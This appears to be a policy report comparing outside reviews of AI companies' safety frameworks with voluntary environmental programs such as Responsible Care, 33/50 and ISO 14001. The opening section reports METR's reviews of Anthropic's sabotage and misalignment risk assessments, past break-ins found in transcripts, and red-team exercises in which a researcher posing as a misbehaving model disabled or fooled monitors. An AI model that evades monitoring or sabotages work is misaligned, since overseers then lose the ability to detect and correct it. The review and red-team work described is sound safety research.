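| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was low |
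| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low | Agreed, but disputed some of the supporting claims |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Risk very low | Thought the report did not adequately support this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Risk low | Agreed as a best guess, but found the report inadequate for ruling misalignment out |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Risk low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

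METR has never concluded that Anthropic's models posed a high risk. It has mostly criticized Anthropic's arguments, and its criticisms have become more serious over time. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it rejected Anthropic's argument for the main conclusion.

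The May review seems to have had some effect. METR (2026) published an updated version alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match the changes described in the update. Supporters of outside review hope for this kind of response, but Casper and his co-authors rarely found a documented response to outside findings.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld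 from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance weakens with every new model, because Anthropic is working to remove the limits on what models can do. A framework is supposed to have its safeguards ready by the time those limits are gone.

The review also had limits. METR staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto their published risk analysis.

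The sharpest disagreement is over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because Anthropic's strictest duties, including its remaining promises to delay, apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate such work. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

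METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

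The size of the acceleration remains very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that the evaluation team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The main analysis of benchmark scores put the rate at 1.9 times the old one, but other assumptions that mostly fit the data about as well gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could reasonably defend a figure a little under two. The stronger complaint is that its public statement was firmer than its internal one, when whether the figure reached two had consequences.

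Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access and free use of their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its recent reviews suggest that it is still willing to criticize them.

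Outside access is also useful because it makes companies check their own records more carefully. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. Its progress report for June 2026 describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because the monitors could not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which they would have caught almost immediately. In October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking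 OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Very little of this evidence covers companies other than Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four companies took part. But among the reviews METR lists, only Anthropic's risk reports have received repeated outside criticism of this kind. Nobody has publicly reviewed Amazon or xAI in this way, so we don't know whether their internal estimates match their public ones.

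### Why detailed promises look worse

Companies that published frameworks early did not reliably keep their pause clauses. Anthropic published first and later withdrew the strongest promise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed a similar course. The date of a company's first framework is evidence of what it was willing to promise when pausing seemed far off. Researchers who use that date to measure commitment should therefore consider the current text separately.

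Counting breaches and retreats would be misleading. Anthropic would have the longest list, partly because it wrote the most specific rules and then published where it fell short. Its 2024 tests can be called three days late because it had promised a date. NVIDIA promises to pause development "when necessary", so it could delay a test for a year without anyone being able to call it late. Mistral and Z.ai have no published framework to break or weaken. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good conduct when a company's rules are missing or too vague to break. This doesn't excuse Anthropic's lapses, and eleven months without filters would be serious at any company.

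A fairer comparison would use conduct that outsiders can observe at every company, whatever its framework contains. One example is the time between a model's public release and its safety report, which was 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42 days for Grok 4. Anyone could calculate it for Mistral's or Alibaba's models too.

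## Did heavier polluters join voluntary environmental programs?

In at least one major program, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care, members had dirtier plants than comparable non-members and cut their emissions no faster through the 1990s. But some other programs attracted cleaner firms, and one government program may have reduced pollution a good deal.

Researchers could test this because larger American factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, whether or not their owners joined a voluntary program. Comparable evidence is scarce for AI developers, both those that have adopted safety frameworks and those that haven't.

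### Why a program might attract poor performers

Companies in the same industry share a reputation, because outsiders usually can't see which of them are careful. When a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic chemicals in 1984 and killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery. Every firm benefits from it but would prefer that the others do the work of maintaining it. A trade association can respond by asking all its members to follow the same code.

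If nobody enforces the code, the program can attract mainly dirty firms, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year to a clean firm and $3 million to a dirty one, which has more lawsuits and protests to fear. Following the code would cost the clean firm $200,000, since it already does most of what the code asks, but it would cost the dirty firm $5 million. If the association expels members that fall short, only the clean firm will join. If it never checks, the dirty firm can join, ignore the code and still gain $3 million. If the association then charges dues of $2 million, only the dirty firm will remain.

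Moral hazard arises after a firm has joined. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compare membership to insurance because, after an accident, a firm can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. This protection gives the firm less reason to spend money preventing accidents. It may adopt the code only symbolically, with policies and paperwork in place but no change in how it runs its plants.

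Free riding is the simplest of the three problems. A firm can stay out, or join and do nothing, and still benefit when the industry's reputation improves. If every firm did this, no program would exist. Lenox argues that programs exist anyway because a few very large firms, such as Dow and DuPont, have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that improving it is profitable for them even when others contribute nothing. He also expects a few "loners" that run clean plants but don't join, perhaps to avoid being associated with the laggards in the program.

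King and Lenox take seriously other scholars' arguments that a program can work without formal penalties. Executives who have to explain poor results to their peers may be embarrassed into improving. A code can also change what managers think their job includes, for instance by making them responsible for what customers do with a chemical after it leaves the plant. Members also meet and exchange methods, some of which save money as well as reduce waste.

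Heavy polluters have the most to learn from a voluntary program and also the most to hide, so the fact that they join doesn't show whether the program improves its members or gives them cover. Members should improve faster than non-members after joining if shaming, norms and learning work, and more slowly if opportunism outweighs them.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls found that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

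The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' use of products, and relations with neighbouring communities. They specified practices but set no performance targets. For example, the pollution prevention code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

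Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the program, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because American antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

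Even the shaming was weak at first, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*, because only a consultant who compiled the results knew how individual members were doing, and there was no deadline for putting the codes into practice. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began to show a committee the names of firms that were behind. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. From 1994, members could also ask for a review of their management systems, but reviewers checked only whether procedures existed, such as a written plan for transport accidents, and not whether they worked. The company decided who could read the report.

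### How King and Lenox measured pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal database of factories' emissions, for 1987 to 1996. They matched it with plant employment records, which left them with 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

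Total emissions would be a poor measure of how well a firm manages its plants, because a big plant emits more than a small one and some products are inherently dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore calculated "relative emissions" in four steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers a duty to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
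2. For each narrow sector of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They subtracted this prediction from what the plant actually emitted and put the result on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than expected.
4. They averaged the scores of a firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

A hypothetical firm has two plants. The first releases 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which counts as 2 units, and 3 pounds of arsenic, which counts as 3. Its total of 5 units is 1 more than the 4 predicted for a plant of its size and sector. If plants in that sector typically miss their predictions by 2 units, its score is +0.5. The second plant releases more, 8 units, but gets a better score of −1 because it belongs to a dirtier sector, where the prediction is 10 and the typical miss is again 2. If the first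 plant has 60% of the firm's employees, the firm scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1, which is slightly cleaner than expected.

King and Lenox designed this measure to exclude a firm's choice to work in a dirty part of the industry. They measured that choice separately, as the average emissions per employee in the sectors where the firm has plants.

### Who belonged to the program

Members of Responsible Care in 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms, as the theory of free riding would predict. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students in New York which companies or brands they recognised. Members also operated in more polluting sectors, and their plants emitted more than other plants of the same size and sector.

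The table below converts King and Lenox's estimates into rough probabilities of membership. The first row describes a firm that is average on every characteristic. Each of the other rows describes a firm that is one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, above average on one characteristic and average on the rest.

| Firm | Chance of membership in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
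| Dirtier than expected for its size and sector | 5% |
| In more polluting sectors | 9% |
| Larger | 9% |
| Better known | 5% |
| More focused on chemicals | 5% |

Firms that polluted more than their direct competitors were more likely to join, but a firm's size and the kind of chemicals it made mattered more. The phrase "dirty firms joined" can refer to firms that pollute more than their direct competitors or to firms whose products are polluting to make. Only the first suggests poor management, and it was more weakly related to membership.

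Another reason to be careful with the 1990 result is that most members had not really chosen Responsible Care. They already belonged to the trade association, which traces its history to 1872 and also lobbied for them, and the program became an added obligation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using a later dataset that runs to 2001, found that 89% of participants' plants had owners that were already in the association in 1988 and 1989. The 1990 figures therefore mostly describe firms that belonged to the association and stayed when membership became slightly more demanding.

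Firms that joined the trade association between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew that membership included Responsible Care. They too were dirtier for their size and sector than firms that stayed out, but the relationship was only about half as strong as in 1990. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join to hide their poor performance, or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations. The program seems to have had a moderate and fairly stable selection effect, without the downward spiral that theory allows.

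### Whether members improved faster

In King and Lenox's main models, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap was statistically significant but small. At the firm level, it was 0.045 points a year, and the standard deviation between firms was 0.8, so members would have taken about 18 years to fall one standard deviation behind.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time. This removes any permanent difference between firms, such as an old plant or an unusual product. But it estimates the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. At the firm level the estimated gap grew to 0.070 points, but the estimate was so imprecise that the gap could have been due to chance. The fixed-effects result is a good reason not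 to claim that Responsible Care made its members worse, but it doesn't support the idea that the program made them better either.

King and Lenox also compared total toxicity-weighted emissions before and after the program began.

Before 1990, future members and nonmembers improved at about the same rate. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for nonmembers but only about 2 for members. This difference remained significant with fixed effects, unlike the gap in relative emissions.

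One explanation is moral hazard, in which members felt protected and made less effort to cut pollution while other firms responded to public pressure. King and Lenox suggest a related explanation, that Responsible Care directed activists' and regulators' attention towards firms outside it. If so, the program may have helped reduce pollution, but mainly among companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox caution that they have only weak evidence that members did worse. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have needed fewer workers for the same output. The study measured a plant's size by its number of employees, so an efficient plant would seem to pollute too much for its size. The main models explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to stay flat for years and then drop when a company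 installs new equipment. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

The study also measured routine emissions, although the industry had created Responsible Care largely in response to an accident. Major accidents are too rare to use for comparing firms, so the program could have made plants safer without the data showing it. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member companies that found some had changed very little and used the program mainly to document or advertise what they already did. But all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that didn't meet the program's criteria. Norms and learning may have worked better in dealings with contractors because companies find it easier to be strict with them than with themselves.

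Lenox called the findings a "black eye" for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and the program's vice president replied that the program was taking the research seriously. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report had credited the research with a direct role in improving the program. The program has required outside certification since 2002.

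### Separating the kind of firm from the effect of joining

If members pollute more than outsiders, joining may have made them worse, or they may have polluted more to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of the program from differences in which firms chose to join. They note that a simple comparison will make the program look worse than it is if firms join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, but better than it is if they were about to cut pollution anyway.

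They also doubted some of the data behind the earlier study. King and Lenox had estimated plants' sizes in earlier years partly from companies' self-reported figures for annual changes in production. Companies entered these figures so inconsistently that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but have no other influence on the plant being studied. Firms decide whether to join, but pollution happens at individual plants, so the circumstances of a firm's other plants can serve as instruments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow. If local regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to belong to a member, but the pressure in New Jersey does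 not directly affect that plant's pollution.

Suppose we sort plants by how much pressure their sister plants face. Where the pressure is strong, 60% of plants belong to members, and where it is weak, 40% do. Average emissions are 103 units in the first group and 100 in the second. If the pressure affects these plants only through membership, the extra 20 percentage points of membership must account for the extra 3 units. Membership would then raise a plant's emissions by 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 units, or about 15%. (The real study used several such variables at once, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.)

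The method depends on that "only" being true. If Dow learned a cheaper way to treat waste in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the comparison would not be valid. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests didn't reveal a problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument is valid.

The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners didn't join. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

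The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Both versions support the safer conclusion that the program did not bring a substantial reduction, but they differ on whether it did harm.

In the earlier version, a simple regression associated membership with roughly 20% more pollution per employee. With instrumental variables, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Selection apparently explains most of the gap between members and outsiders. The same version estimated that the program significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

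Neither version can rule out that Responsible Care helped members and outsiders alike, for example by spreading cleaner technology, because a comparison between the two groups would miss a shared benefit. The studies also don't show whether members put their effort into the safety codes instead.

### The 33/50 program

In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a voluntary program that asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The targets were not enforceable, but the public could track progress in the Toxic Release Inventory. Participants had to file a plan, and more than 82% set specific targets of their own. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, starting with the 509 largest emitters, and the 1,294 that accepted accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

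Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied just over 300 manufacturers that the EPA invited in the first year. Participants and non-participants differed widely before the program had any effect:

| Average per firm | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, 1990 | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals, 1990 (million pounds) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
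| Clean-air inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Share facing a clean-air enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Hazardous-waste sites for which the firm might be liable | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Heavier polluters were more likely to join. Participants released almost eight times as much pollution as non-participants, but they also had about seven times as many employees, so on these averages they released only slightly more per employee. Innes and Sam found that higher releases still predicted joining after controlling for employment and other differences. More inspections and a recent enforcement action also predicted joining.

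Innes and Sam think firms joined partly in the hope that regulators would go easier on them. The EPA officially denied offering this, but Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections of a firm's facilities by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. If participants had done nothing in return, this would have been a textbook case of adverse selection, because the heaviest polluters would have gained protection just by promising to pollute less.

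But participants seem to have cut their pollution. Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% among participants and by 42.9% among other firms. To correct for selection, Innes and Sam estimated how likely each firm was to join, then allowed for the possibility that unobserved reasons for joining also affected its emissions. They estimate that participation led to a cumulative reduction of more than 45% of participants' 1990 emissions.

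From 1988 to 1990, future participants cut their releases by 18.5%, compared with 35.5% for firms that stayed out. These figures give little support to critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of the required cuts and could take credit for them.

The size of the program's effect is disputed, though. Innes and Sam report that Khanna and Damon estimated it at less than 19% in 1999, and that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that it disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms. Releases were falling everywhere, so ignoring the general trend would overstate the program's effect. Innes and Sam also accounted for changes over time and still found a large effect in a broader range of manufacturers.

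One reason to doubt their estimate is that between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year after these firms had joined. New plans and technical help from the EPA might have worked that fast, but firms might also have joined when they had already scheduled cuts for the following year. The correction for selection is meant to account for this, but it depends on whether they modelled the decision to join correctly. The overall evidence is consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one.

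The 33/50 program also shows that a voluntary program hasn't failed just because heavy polluters join it. The EPA invited the largest emitters first because they had the most pollution to cut, and a program with only clean firms could have cut little. Adverse selection becomes harmful when dirty firms get the benefits of membership without having to change. Numerical targets and public emissions data made a lack of change harder to hide in 33/50 than in Responsible Care.

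### Ski resorts, and programs that expelled members

Sustainable Slopes, which the American ski industry's trade association launched in 2000, looked more like Responsible Care. It had no specific environmental standards, no outside oversight and no penalties for poor performance. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon studied ski areas in the western United States in 2004 and found that outsiders tended to give participants lower environmental ratings than non-participants. The industry is small, and the correlation doesn't show whether joining changed anything, but it suggests that adverse selection isn't limited to the chemical industry.

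The most direct evidence on what prevents adverse selection comes from Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade association programs, which covered more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, heavier polluters tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

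Nash's chapter describes expulsions by the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers. The association started its own program in 1991 and suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline, in July 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to let an outside body review their written policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site inspections, it expelled nine more for refusing them. It wouldn't publish the companies' names, so the penalty was mostly the loss of membership.

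The distributors were strict because the manufacturers they worked with wanted them to be. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on their distributors, and a manufacturer could drop a distributor. A credible program helped distributors keep that business and avoid a separate audit by every manufacturer. The manufacturers' own association faced no similar pressure from customers in the early 1990s, and it depended on its members' dues.

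A regulator can play the same role. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Researchers consider the institute a success, though it also had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another.

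Lenox himself calls it speculation that expulsion explains the difference between the four programs. Four is a very small sample, and the programs also differed in other ways, including their industries and how ambitious their codes were. The causation could also run the other way, since an association whose members are mostly clean can be strict without losing many of them, while one full of laggards would have to expel the firms that fund it.

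## Did late or unverified members do less?

Late members did less in an American climate program for electric utilities, where only the firms that joined at the start cut emissions more than nonmembers did. The evidence on outside checks is less consistent. Factories with a certified environmental management system seem to have broken clean-air rules less often than similar factories without one, but members of Responsible Care didn't measurably improve after their trade association made them hire auditors.

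### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge program

In 1993 the Clinton administration promised to bring American greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and it was considering tradable permits. Electric utilities had a lot to lose, since power generation produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create a voluntary alternative called Climate Challenge. Each utility that joined signed an agreement with the Department of Energy, chose its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but imposed no penalty for missing a target, and a utility could leave at any time. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

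Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. After more than a year of negotiations, 62 joined the program at a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never did. The ceremony is a sensible dividing line because the early joiners had helped write the rules, while the late joiners signed up after the program had been set up and publicized.

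The two groups differed before they joined. The table compares each with the utilities that stayed out, holding the other characteristics constant:

| Characteristic | Early joiners | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Support for environmental laws among their states' members of Congress | Higher | No clear difference |
| Spending on dealings with regulators | Higher | No clear difference |
| Membership of the trade association | More likely | No clear difference |
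| Among the four largest sellers in a state | More likely | No clear difference |
| Spending on air pollution controls | Higher | Lower |
| Share of electricity from fossil fuels | No clear difference | Lower |
| Number of subsidiaries | Higher | Higher |

Early joiners were prominent firms that faced political pressure and had already spent money on cleaner air. Late joiners faced no more pressure than non-members and had spent less on pollution controls than either early joiners or non-members. Much of this spending went on equipment such as scrubbers, which remove sulphur but not carbon dioxide, so it is better evidence of a firm's general attitude to pollution than of its climate policy.

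Delmas and Montes-Sancho then compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners reduced their emissions rate significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not.

The size of the early joiners' reduction is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1%, against 1.6% for all participants, and these appear to be yearly figures. In their example, a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. That is a 70% fall, or about 14% of the starting level in each of five years. The average utility in the sample got 78% of its electricity from fossil fuels, and it could hardly have cut its emissions that much without replacing most of its power stations. The model compares a utility that was certain to join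 early with one that was certain to stay out, and few real utilities are close to either extreme.

### Why late cooperation may have been symbolic

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call cooperation symbolic when a firm joins but doesn't improve significantly more than firms outside. They argue that late joiners had little reason to do more. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that joined after that could do nothing without making the program look like a failure. Meanwhile, staying out had begun to draw embarrassing criticism, which a utility could avoid just by signing. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

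This account is plausible, but "symbolic" here describes only the result, so a utility that joined late and tried but failed to cut its emissions would get the same label. Late joiners also had less time. Ten of their 18 agreements (one agreement could cover several utilities) date from 1997 or 1998, which left two or three years to change how the firms generated electricity. With only 21 late joiners, the estimate for this group is too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement.

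The program may also not deserve credit for what the early joiners achieved. They had already invested in pollution control, and the department had suggested that registered reductions might count as credits under a future law, so firms that were going to cut emissions anyway had a good reason to sign quickly. Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to correct for this by first predicting which utilities would join early. They based these predictions partly on political pressure, which they assumed affected emissions only through membership. But a utility whose politicians favour strict environmental laws may well reduce its emissions whether or not it joins. Early joining was therefore probably a good sign that a firm intended to cut emissions, even if the program itself changed little.

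There is some evidence of the same pattern in other programs. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a study of WasteWise, a government recycling and waste program, in which late joiners also failed to follow up with action. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that Michael Toffel and Michael Russo both found better environmental performance among early adopters of ISO 14001. Unlike Climate Challenge, that program offers outside audits.

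### What an ISO 14001 certificate requires

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to track its effects on the environment and try to reduce them. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996. To meet it, a factory must review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, decide who is responsible for what, and have a way of correcting problems. A factory may declare for itself that it meets the standard, but it must pass an outside audit to get a certificate and further audits every year to keep it.

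An ISO 14001 auditor examines a factory's management system rather than its pollution, so a factory with high emissions can pass if its procedures are good. Yin and Schmeidler (2008) explain in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* that the standard sets no performance requirements and that firms don't have to tell the public how much they pollute.

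Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certified factories obeyed the law more than uncertified ones. They used government records for 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as violating clean-air rules. They controlled for its size, industry, inspections, state laws, and record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed in practice. They also corrected for unobserved reasons why a facility might both seek a certificate and break the rules.

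They estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The averages they report are 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year, so most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical corrections. These corrections may well be right, because the facilities that sought certificates did not have the best compliance records. Facilities that had been in violation about half the time were nearly twice as likely to get a certificate as those that had always complied or never had.

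If Potoski and Prakash are right, certification improved the facilities that got it. But it attracted facilities with mediocre records and made them only slightly better than average, so a customer or neighbour who used the certificate to pick out law-abiding factories would have avoided only about four days of violations a year.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system helps firms that break rules out of ignorance, while the audit deters deliberate violations. They have no direct evidence for this. They also couldn't see which other voluntary programs the facilities had joined, so those programs may have caused some of the improvement.

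### Why studies of ISO 14001 disagree

The evidence on whether certified facilities pollute less is more divided than the evidence on whether they obey the law. *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash's study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others. But a 2005 study by Andrew King and others, as summarised by Vidovic and colleagues, found no correlation between certification and emissions reductions. Certification mainly showed outsiders that a firm was working on its management system.

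Researchers disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. Suppose a management system cuts a factory's waste by 10% whether or not anyone audits it. Certified factories will then produce 10% less waste than factories with no system, but no less than factories with an uncertified one. The first comparison makes the system's benefit look like an effect of certification. Yin and Schmeidler list four studies that made the second comparison and found that certification added little. They also list two that found it did help, so the choice of comparison group cannot be the whole explanation.

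The effect may also depend on how much a site pollutes. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) studied American manufacturers of transport equipment. Certification significantly reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most, and it did not reduce releases sent off site. A study with many large polluters could therefore find a benefit that a study of smaller ones would miss.

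Perhaps the most important reason is that factories with the same certificate do very different things. *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) reports case studies of nine certified organisations in Canada. In most, daily practice was only loosely connected to the certified system, and employees generally had a vague understanding of its requirements. Organisations that followed the standard rigorously often did improve, but mostly in technical and administrative ways. The cases show that a firm can pass the audit without changing much of its ordinary work, but nine are too few to tell us how common that is.

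*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified and uncertified facilities and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. But certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. So certification could be associated with better performance in one sample and not in another simply because the first contained more firms that had implemented the standard well.

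Yin and Schmeidler reached a similar conclusion from a survey of American certificate holders. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily operations or added measurable goals of their own were more likely to report environmental improvements. This evidence is weaker because the facilities reported their own results, and managers who are proud of the system may exaggerate them.

Firms had reasons to want the certificate even if they had no interest in the system. Ford, for instance, required its suppliers to be certified. Such a supplier has to satisfy the auditor, but its own managers decide whether to go further.

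### Responsible Care after certification

Responsible Care is a useful test of outside checks because its members had gone without them for more than a decade. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced mandatory certification in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to finish their first audits. Accredited auditors had to visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The association modelled the scheme on ISO 14001 and let members earn both certificates through a single audit. It also required members to disclose environmental information on the association's website.

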